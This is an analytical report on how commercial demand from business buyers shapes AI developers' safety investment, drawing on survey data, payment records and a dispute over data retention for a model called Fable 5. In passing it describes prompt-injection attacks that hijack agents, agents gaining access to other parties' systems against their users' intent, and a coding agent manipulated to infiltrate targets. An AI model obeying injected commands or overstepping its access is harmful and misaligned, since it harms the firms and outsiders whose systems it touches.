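# Commercial pressure and safety investment at AI developers: how business demand for capability shapes safety priorities

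## What AI companies sell, and what safety costs them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Capability means the difficulty, length and variety of the tasks a model can complete. Raising it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, first to train the model and then to run it for customers. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A company in that position has to sell a great deal, and its best prospects are other businesses. It also has to decide how many chips and researchers, and how much time, to devote to making its models safe. People in and around the industry disagree about whether business customers lead developers to devote more or less to safety.

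### Subscriptions, tokens and agents

The most familiar product is the subscription, a fixed monthly fee for fuller use of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Most users don't subscribe. PYMNTS reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest use computing power without paying, although OpenAI has begun to show advertisements.

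Businesses often pay by the token instead, for example when they build a model into their own software. A token is a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of one, and the developer charges for every token its model reads or writes. Metered use of this kind brought Anthropic about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

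Agents increase the usage that customers pay for. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. A coding agent reads a program's files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and it consumes tokens at each step. OpenAI built its agent Codex for programmers, but by June 2026 about a fifth of its five million weekly users had non-technical jobs, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers, according to Expansión's *OpenAI ya genera 40% de sus ingresos con empresas* (2026). In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work. It can search for information, work inside a customer's connected applications and files, and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

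These products have shifted OpenAI's revenue toward businesses. In WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said businesses provided about 20% of revenue when she arrived in 2024 and 40% in April 2026. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that businesses had overtaken consumers as the biggest source of revenue by the third quarter, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credited to the coding agents. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped Sora, its video app for consumers, and Friar said this was to ensure the next model had enough computing power. Enterprise demand, meaning what businesses want from AI models and will pay for, was already determining how OpenAI used its chips.

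Business customers are valuable but easy to lose. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) noted in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five of them supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long contract and can cut their spending at any time. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". He was referring partly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

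### Whom a safety measure protects

"Safety" covers measures with quite different beneficiaries, and the difference decides who might pay for them.

Safety for the buyer mainly protects the paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency's customer service chatbot. When someone asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives legal advice it is not qualified to give, and the agency's reputation suffers. Training the model to avoid such answers protects the agency. Resistance to hijacked instructions also protects the buyer. In this kind of attack, someone hides a command in an email or on a web page, an agent reads it and obeys it as if it came from the user, and the firm that connected the agent to its files loses them.

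Safety for third parties mainly protects people outside the sale. It includes stopping malicious users from designing biological weapons with a model's help and preventing loss of control, where a system pursues its own ends and people cannot stop it. Anthropic warned of both risks in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It wrote that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

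Some safety measures benefit both customers and third parties. The clearest is keeping an agent within the limits its user has set. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its models could act against a user's intent, for instance by gaining access to other parties' systems. If a bank's agent broke into a supplier's server during a routine task, it would harm the supplier and create a legal problem for the bank. Better control of the agent would protect both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more general argument to Fortune, saying that businesses want models they can easily control and understand and that the world needs the same models to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

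The overlap is limited, though, because an agent that follows its user's wishes perfectly will also follow the wishes of a user who wants a weapon. Making agents controllable helps prevent accidents and loss of control, but does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Why the buyer pays for its own protection

Tsoy defines the profit of a firm that uses an AI model as its sales minus production costs, the fee for the model, safety spending and the cost of accidents. Accidents cost the firm money by damaging its reputation or bringing a regulator's penalty. Because avoiding them raises its profit, the firm will either train the model further on its own data or pay the developer for a safer one. In the basic version of Tsoy's economic model, the developer bears no accident costs and gains from safety only because a safer AI model commands a higher fee.

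Neither the developer nor its customers bear the cost of harm to outsiders unless a court, a regulator or a loss of reputation imposes it on them. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a sale that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers and could add a safeguard that costs each of them $10,000 a year, or $10 million in all, and prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year. If that harm would otherwise fall evenly on the customers, each pays $10,000 to save $50,000. If it would fall on strangers, each customer pays $10,000 and saves nothing, so a rival without the safeguard can undercut the developer, even though the safeguard would make the world as a whole $40 million a year better off.

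A business customer has little self-interested reason to pay for safeguards against an engineered epidemic. An epidemic would harm the firm too, but its choice of AI supplier barely changes the chance of one, and it would bear only a small share of the damage.

Liability can shift some of the cost back to the developer. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), President Trump and others who expect AI to turn out safe point to the prospect of civil or criminal liability for companies that sell unsafe products. Liability should work tolerably well for harms of ordinary size, but it cannot fully cover the largest ones, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance allow. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

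Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company told the public little about the risks to them. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. The filing does show that a company accounts for harm to outsiders as a threat to itself. Muppidi and Hirsch noted that Anthropic listed catastrophe alongside the product liability and loss of reputation it would face as a result.

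Tsoy's account deals with lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophic risks, so it should not be applied to such cases.

### The forms that safety investment takes

Safety investment is the computing power, staff and time that a developer uses, and the sales it forgoes, to reduce harm. Much of it never appears on an invoice, and customers can see only part of it.

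| Form | What the developer gives up | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety research | Chips that could train or run a more capable model | Nothing directly |
| Monitoring while models run | Chips and engineers to screen requests and answers | Delays, false alarms, stored conversations |
| Staff | Researchers who could be raising capability | Nothing directly |
| Testing time | Weeks between the end of training and the first sale | Little, unless a rival gets there first |
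| Refused requests | The sale, and sometimes the customer | The refusal, at once |
| Restricted access | Sales to everyone outside an approved group | Exclusion, or a head start for those let in |
| Delayed release | Revenue that the new model would have earned | The wait, if they need the new model |

Customers are least able to judge safety investment when it takes the form of research computing power and staff. Anthropic acknowledged in a draft of its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company put safety's share of its research computing at 6% in one sample week in July 2026. Customers will neither leave over that figure nor reward it, and if the company halved it, hardly any of them could tell from using the product.

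Monitoring is easier to notice. It relies on classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into harmless and suspect, and it may require the developer to keep records of conversations that a business would rather have deleted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons for a weak third quarter. He also lists several unpopular models and a strong rival product, so it is unclear how much data retention contributed.

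Refusals mostly affect customers whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A security firm that tests its clients' defences needs much the same help as an attacker, while an accountant may never be refused. A developer can also refuse a whole category of use. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, Nolan reported.

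Restricting access to a model for safety can bring a developer commercial benefits as well as costs, because the same decision can protect the public and please its largest customers. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected customers because of the model's apparent skill at finding and exploiting computer vulnerabilities, according to WTOP News. Other customers had to go without it, but early access was a privilege for those selected. The bank JPMorgan Chase has joined the restricted cybersecurity programmes of both Anthropic and OpenAI, Mint reported.

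Delay is probably the most expensive item in the table. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a delay of a few months uses up much of the time when a model earns the most. Anthropic has accepted such a cost at least once. It put off training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

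### Two claims about competition

One view is that competition creates a race to the bottom on safety. Each developer fears that time and chips spent on safety will let a rival pull ahead, so each spends less than it would if all of them could agree on a level. Mills attributes this view to critics of the industry, who point to valuations in the trillions and a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. These sums establish a motive to cut safety spending, but they don't prove that any developer has done so.

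Better evidence comes from Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge to pause development if capability far outstripped its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the decision by saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even this evidence calls for some caution, since a company that loosens its own rules has an interest in blaming its rivals.

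The opposing view is that customers who need trustworthy products pay for safety. Amodei's remark about controllable models makes this argument briefly, though he sells such models. The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth* argues that businesses will not hand over their data, workflows and decisions to models they do not trust. But the article also weakens the broader case, since more time for safety research and testing does not by itself make a chief executive more willing to connect an agent to payroll. Businesses ask instead for transparency and controls over their own data, which protect the buyer.

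The two claims can therefore both be true. Competition for business customers might lead developers to spend more on the data security and reliable agents that buyers inspect, and less on work to protect third parties, which buyers cannot see. If the more hopeful view also holds for that work, stronger protection against misuse and loss of control should win developers business, or at least not lose them any. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", which implies that the pressure exists.

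The claims are hard to tell apart because models became more capable, revenue multiplied and incidents mounted all at once in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated the company's coding agent in an attempt to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Safety spending almost certainly rose too as the companies grew. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses went from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, The Indian Express reported, so a fixed share of that spending for safety would have nearly quadrupled too.

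A rise in total safety spending could have many causes. Customers may have demanded more safety, incidents may have frightened managers into spending more, more dangerous models may have needed more safeguards, or richer companies may have been able to afford them. Researchers cannot separate these causes using totals alone. Safety's share of the budget is more useful evidence, as are cases where one developer's competitive position changed while its rivals' did not, and experiments that vary competition and hold other conditions constant.

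## What business buyers say in surveys

Between 2024 and 2026, investors, consultancies and pollsters surveyed thousands of managers about how their businesses choose AI suppliers. The managers often rated security nearly as highly as the quality of a model's answers. But the published questions almost never covered harm to third parties, so the surveys are much better evidence of how much buyers value their own safety than of how much they value other people's.

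### Why companies change models

The result most favourable to safety comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In 2024 Menlo surveyed 600 IT decision-makers and reported why their organisations moved to a new large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. Willison (2024) reproduced these figures on his blog.

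These figures add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. They are also too close together to rank, because even in a random sample of 600, chance can shift each figure by about four percentage points in either direction. The safer conclusion is that buyers mentioned security and safety about as often as price or performance.

For its mid-year market update a year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups with at least $5 million in venture funding. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61% gave performance as their main reason for switching supplier, 36% price, and only 22% security and compliance. The sharp fall in the security figure may reflect changes in the survey rather than less concern about safety, since Menlo had surveyed a different group of people and "compliance"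 had apparently replaced "safety" in the answer. Only 11% of the respondents had changed supplier in the previous year. If Menlo put the question to them alone, the percentages are based on about 17 people.

Menlo surveyed another 495 US decision-makers in November 2025. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) used the answers mainly to estimate spending and market shares. They predicted that customers would pay more for performance in demanding work such as coding, and that AI users would increasingly want to be able to explain and govern agents' decisions. They expected governments, rather than customers, to ask for audit logs of agents' actions. Menlo had invested in Goodfire, one of the companies they expected to benefit.

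### What buyers look for

Other sponsors asked buyers what matters when they choose a model, whether or not they had recently changed one. For its *2025 State of AI Report* (2025), the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed 300 executives at software companies in April 2025 and asked them to pick their three most important considerations. For models in customer products, 74% picked accuracy, more than any other consideration. For models used by a company's own staff, cost ranked slightly above accuracy, and 50% picked privacy, compared with 34% for customer products, perhaps because the internal models read the company's own files.

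ICONIQ has repeated the survey twice. Its *2026 State of AI* (2026) shows that accuracy and reliability still ranked first and cost second in December 2025. SaaStr (2026) reported that security and privacy moved up the ranking in the second quarter of 2026, as did a combined item for service agreements and SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on how well a supplier protects its customers' data.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found a similar shift earlier. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said that all the models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more.

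The firm's next survey covered 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) found in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that over a third of the companies now preferred closed models, which the developer keeps under its control. To the authors' surprise, data security was one of the reasons. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Large customers had evidently come to trust developers with their data, although the survey doesn't show whether better security or familiarity had persuaded them.

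The largest recent survey is *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), for which the polling company Morning Consult questioned 3,003 US managers in July 2026. The 500 who worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees rated how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. Of this group, 78% called accuracy and quality very important and 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, a difference within the four-point margin of error. Total cost ranked eighth of the 12 factors.

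The table shows these results alongside a small online poll, Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, in which 70 participants each chose one priority other than cost. A dash means no figure is available.

| Survey and measure | Capability | Speed | Price | Security | Safety for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo 2024, quoted by Willison: reasons for moving to a new model | Performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% | – | 44% | 46%, combined with safety | Not separated from security |
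| Menlo 2025, reported by heise: reasons for switching | 61% | – | 36% | 22%, combined with compliance | – |
| ICONIQ, April 2025: top three for customer products | Accuracy 74% | Response time 25% | 57% | Privacy 34%, SOC 2 and service agreements 14% | Not on the list |
| ICONIQ, April 2025: top three for internal use | Accuracy 72% | Response time 13% | 74% | Privacy 50%, SOC 2 and service agreements 26% | Not on the list |
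| Morning Consult, July 2026: "very important" at the largest companies | Accuracy and quality 78% | – | 52% | 75% | – |
| Gartner poll: top priority other than cost | Performance and accuracy 36% | – | Not asked | Privacy and security 23% | Not on the list |

The results differ partly because the questions took different forms. A manager could call all 12 of Morning Consult's factors very important, while ICONIQ's respondents could choose only three. ICONIQ's method is closer to a developer's decision, since chips and staff used for one purpose are not available for another. Security does worse under that method, especially for products sold to customers.

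The form of the question cannot fully explain the results, because price ranked second of ten in ICONIQ's survey and eighth of twelve in Morning Consult's. The respondents' types of business probably matter too. A software company that resells a model's output pays for every token its customers use, so an expensive model reduces its profit margin. For a large manufacturer or bank, the AI bill is a small part of total costs.

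Speed is harder to compare because the surveys measured different kinds of it. ICONIQ asked about response time. Futurum, a research firm, asked what mattered in an AI supplier, and 39% chose how quickly a system could be running, fewer than chose expertise (52%) or price (45%). Quinn reports in *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY* that the consultancy EY surveyed more than 1,500 firms about technology and telecoms suppliers in general and found that cybersecurity had overtaken speed of delivery as the most important quality.

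Buyers' impatience for the next model makes a long safety test expensive for a developer, but none of these figures measures that impatience. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that companies often dealt directly with developers to get the latest model as soon as it was available.

### What holds companies back from using agents

Respondents rank security first more consistently when asked about obstacles to using AI. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries. KPMG reported that 42% cited data privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to wider use of AI, and 34% cited poor data. TechInformed adds that 31% cited regulatory uncertainty and 24% cited gaps in risk management and governance.

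The concern is sharper for agents, which can act on a company's files as well as read them. In a separate KPMG survey of 130 respondents, 75% put security, compliance and auditability (the ability to reconstruct what an agent did) among the most critical requirements for deploying agents. IBM, which sells AI systems to businesses, surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026, according to Rallies' *IBM Study*. Nearly six in ten named security and compliance as top barriers to using agents more widely, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which covered 306 senior executives in 38 countries, also found that cybersecurity and data were the main obstacles. These buyers most wanted agents to have security credentials and be able to connect with other software.

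Companies have also acted on these worries, which is more persuasive than a rating because precautions cost money. By early 2026, 63% of leaders in another KPMG survey required a person to check agents' output, up from 22% a year earlier (KPMG, 2026). Those checks use up some of the labour that agents are supposed to save. In a Harvard Business Review survey, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (reported in Fortune, 2025).

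The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, and 74% said their organisation had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that the leading cause was exposure of customer data, followed by false answers or damage to the brand. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells to companies that communicate with customers. Even if the true share is much lower, a developer whose agents leaked less data would have a more valuable product.

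### What respondents meant by safety

Menlo's 2024 survey combined security and safety in one answer, which its published sentence does not define, so a manager worried about a data leak and one worried about biological weapons would both have chosen it. The same survey's findings on failed AI projects suggest that most respondents were thinking of risks to their own business. The reported causes of failure were unexpected implementation costs (26%), data privacy (21%), disappointing returns (18%) and false answers (15%).

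Similar terms in other reports also usually refer to the buyer's interests. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found in its 2024 report on business buyers that companies adopted open-weight models mainly for customisation and "control", which it defined as security for the company's own data and an understanding of why a model gives a particular output. The research firm Forrester (2024) included "model alignment" among its 21 criteria for judging models. Forrester counted alignment among the tools that let a business configure and govern the models it uses, though the term often means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

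"Trust" is just as ambiguous. Executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz in January 2026 connected it with accuracy and explanations. Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* describes buyers who distrust AI suppliers because they expect to become dependent on one and then face higher prices. In a Deloitte survey, 77% of companies said that where an AI system is developed is a key factor in choosing technology. A developer could satisfy all these buyers without doing anything about weapons misuse or loss of control.

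Three of the published items come closer to safety for third parties:

- ICONIQ offered "regulatory and ethical considerations" as a difficulty in deploying models, and 20% of respondents put it in their top three for customer products. It was an obstacle rather than a reason to choose a supplier, and it combined ethics with the buyer's own legal duties.
- KPMG asked about the most difficult challenge AI would pose for society as a whole before 2030. Cyber misuse and misuse by employees came first with 44%, up from 32%, according to KPMG (2026). This does concern people outside the company, but KPMG did not ask whether it affected what the respondents bought.
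- McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which draws on about 500 organisations, describes the risks of agents that take unintended actions, misuse tools or exceed their limits. Buyers who demand protection against these failures also protect outsiders, but they may be thinking only of their own losses.

None of the published questions asked buyers whether they would choose one developer over another because it did more to prevent weapons misuse or loss of control. Morning Consult's article lists only some of its 12 factors, so one of the others could be closer to this question. The omission is weak evidence about what managers care about, because they couldn't choose an answer they weren't offered. It is better evidence of what the sponsors, who know this market well, expect to influence a purchase.

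Buyers' demands can still help people who are not party to their contracts with developers. Data security protects the people whose records a company holds. Compliance can also serve the public. In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of respondents at the largest companies said legal, risk and compliance requirements were very important. If a law required businesses to use models with tested safeguards against weapons misuse, those buyers would have a reason to ask for the safeguards.

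Pollsters do ask citizens about risks to the public. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries on how citizens weigh innovation against safety, among other choices about regulation. A purchasing manager who favors strict standards as a voter may still have no instruction from an employer to pay for them.

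### Sponsors, samples and behaviour

Many of the sponsors have a stake in the answers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. KPMG has a global alliance with Anthropic. ICONIQ's sample includes companies it has invested in, and ICONIQ warns in its 2026 report that the report gives no information about conflicts of interest, "which may be significant".

The two venture capital firms each found that the developer they had invested in was ahead. Menlo estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. Seven weeks later, Andreessen Horowitz estimated that OpenAI had about 56% of spending among the companies it surveyed. Menlo counted spending by startups, many of which build coding products on Anthropic's models, while Andreessen Horowitz left startups out. Andreessen Horowitz also disclosed its stake and checked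 its results against outside data. The difference in respondents was probably enough to change the leader without either firm distorting its figures, and it could as easily change how security and price rank among buyers' priorities.

It is hard to tell which way a sponsor's interest would bias the answers about safety. Anthropic presents itself as taking safety seriously, so it suited Menlo for "security and safety" to rank first in 2024. By 2025 Anthropic led the market for coding models, so it also suited Menlo for performance to rank first.

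Several of the samples are also small. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for answers near 50%, and the Andreessen Horowitz sample was not random. An outside firm selected executives whose companies already used AI, which excluded companies that had rejected it as too risky. The authors acknowledged that advanced users might be over-represented.

The executives who answer surveys do not always choose the AI products their companies use. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users rather than a central purchasing department. A programmer who pays for a coding tool with a personal card has probably not read its security report.

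Some of what companies do also seems at odds with their stated concerns. Three-quarters of senior leaders told KPMG that they were worried about cybersecurity and privacy, yet businesses have adopted AI rapidly, Cybersecurity Dive noted. Only 21% of the software companies in ICONIQ's mid-2026 survey deliberately attacked their own AI products to find weaknesses, according to SaaStr. The concern may still be sincere, since a company can fear a leak and judge that the benefits of AI are larger. But a developer can't tell from a high rating for security how much revenue better security would bring.

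### What buyers would pay for safety

Economists have a better method for this problem, the choice experiment. Respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several features, including price, and the researchers work out from the choices how much each feature is worth. For AI models the calculation could start from a simple formula:

value = a × accuracy + s × security + m × misuse protection − c × price

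The letters stand for weights that the researchers estimate from the choices. Dividing s by c gives the price increase that buyers would accept for one more step of security, and dividing m by c gives the same for protection against misuse. With invented numbers, if s is 0.6, m is 0.1, and c is 0.02 for each percentage point added to the price, buyers would pay 30% more for the security and 5% more for the misuse protection.

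No published experiment appears to have estimated these amounts for business buyers. The closest attempt is one question in *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* (2025), from the software company Perspective AI. Thirty-two of 43 business buyers refused an offer of 20% faster integration in exchange for 10% less accuracy. The offer included no safety feature or price, so the answers can't be used to estimate willingness to pay for either kind of safety.

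Researchers have examined the general public's preferences in more detail. Under the registered plan for *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, about 5,000 US adults will choose between hypothetical AI assistants, and researchers will calculate what they would pay for particular features. Half will see only private companies' assistants, and the other half can also choose a public one. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, 533 Australians compared medical AI systems that differed in accuracy, independence from human decisions, cost to the patient, treatment time and data privacy, and preferred the more accurate ones. But patients have a personal stake in accuracy, so their choices cannot show what a company would pay to protect strangers.

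Research on road safety offers a more suitable design. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) studied whether people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of traffic accidents depends on whether the measure is a private or a public good, in *The value of safety or the value of the good?* A similar study could ask one group of AI buyers what they would pay for a safeguard for their own data, and another group what they would pay for a safeguard that prevents the same amount of expected harm to outsiders. The difference between the two amounts would measure how much less buyers value safety for third parties. Both amounts would probably be too high, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, according to the registration for *FCA Public*, an experiment on attitudes to AI systems.

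## What business buyers pay for and what makes them leave

Payments are a better guide than survey answers to what companies will give up for security. Ramp, a US firm that handles other companies' expenses, publishes the most detailed payment figures. Its AI Index tracks how many of Ramp's business customers pay each AI developer each month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. The Decoder (2026) cautions that the index measures which developers companies pay, not how much they use the products, although Ramp also publishes some spending figures.

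### How quickly spending moves

In March 2025, 7% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. By April 2026, 34.4% did, and Anthropic had passed OpenAI, at 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Data from Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, also showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in March 2026. Ramp has since changed its method, so its later figures are not comparable with these, but Anthropic was still ahead in October 2026, with 44.8% to OpenAI's 40.6%.

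Few of Anthropic's new customers seem to have left OpenAI. Between January and April 2026, Anthropic's business adoption rose about 15 percentage points, while OpenAI's fell by less than four. *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, reported that 16% of businesses paid both companies in January, twice the share of a year earlier. A company with two accounts can move its spending from one developer to the other without closing either account, and Kharazian called the cost of switching between models minimal in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026).

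The adoption figures don't capture most of that movement. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by late August its annualised revenue was 35% higher than at the start of the quarter, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Yet the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points in July. Consumers probably contributed some of the extra revenue, but existing business customers must also have been spending more.

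Much of the money goes to coding. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026 engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to rise as Anthropic did, first with a coding product and then with a popular general agent. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 points in October, to 6.3%. New models also arrive with publicity and sometimes lower prices, so the figures can't isolate the effect of capability.

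Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. In October the median company in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, about 625 times the $16.32 spent by the median company overall. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Their needs are similar, so a model or restriction that annoys one is likely to annoy many of the others.

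### Weak sales of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with unusually heavy safeguards. It was the company's most capable model for general use, but businesses bought surprisingly little of it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens companies bought from Anthropic over a month and 11.4% of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models.

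Price is the simpler explanation for buyers' reluctance, though safeguards may also have put some off. Fable cost about twice as much as Sol. In July businesses spent three and a half times as much on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 as on Fable, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduced. Late that month Anthropic released Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable and better at many tasks. Within about a month, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable. The analysts and investors Hammond interviewed also blamed price first. Kharazian told him that Fable's data rules had held back adoption too, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

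### The dispute over stored conversations

Companies with confidential data often negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable, Anthropic insisted on keeping both for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explained that the rule overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its safety systems flagged it.

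*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives Anthropic's reasons for storing records of customers' exchanges. An attacker can divide an operation among many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. Software that examines one exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stored records would help Anthropic protect outsiders from cyberattacks and notice when someone had stolen a customer's login details, but customers had to let another company hold their confidential information.

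Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable within a day of the launch, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Microsoft worried that a rival might gain access to flagged material during an investigation, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model because storing the data would break privacy rules. The security chiefs of two customers, Databricks and Stripe, praised the data retention policy, but they did so in Anthropic's own launch material, which was unlikely to include criticism.

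In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' conversations. Anthropic gave way in early September. Its new system, which it said it had developed with more than 100 customers, keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still scans them for signs of serious misuse, but it sends the warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look. Thompson and Sharp, in their newsletter Stratechery, attribute the change to Anthropic's need to make money and competition from OpenAI.

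This is the best evidence from the Fable episodes that business customers can weaken a safeguard for third parties. The new arrangement should work well when a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the suspect. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention before the new system was ready, so for those customers it gave up, at least temporarily, the stored records it had described as necessary for effective detection. Everyone else still had to accept 30 days of storage unless Anthropic had expressly authorised an exception, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

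Competition may not be the whole explanation. Many of the objectors faced legal limits on who could see their data, so they might have refused the original terms even without a rival. Anthropic describes the retention rules as its own policy and introduced them with the launch on June 9, three days before the government intervened, so Hammond's article is probably wrong to attribute them to the Trump administration.

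### Nearly three weeks without the model

On June 12, the U.S. government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable began to return the next day.

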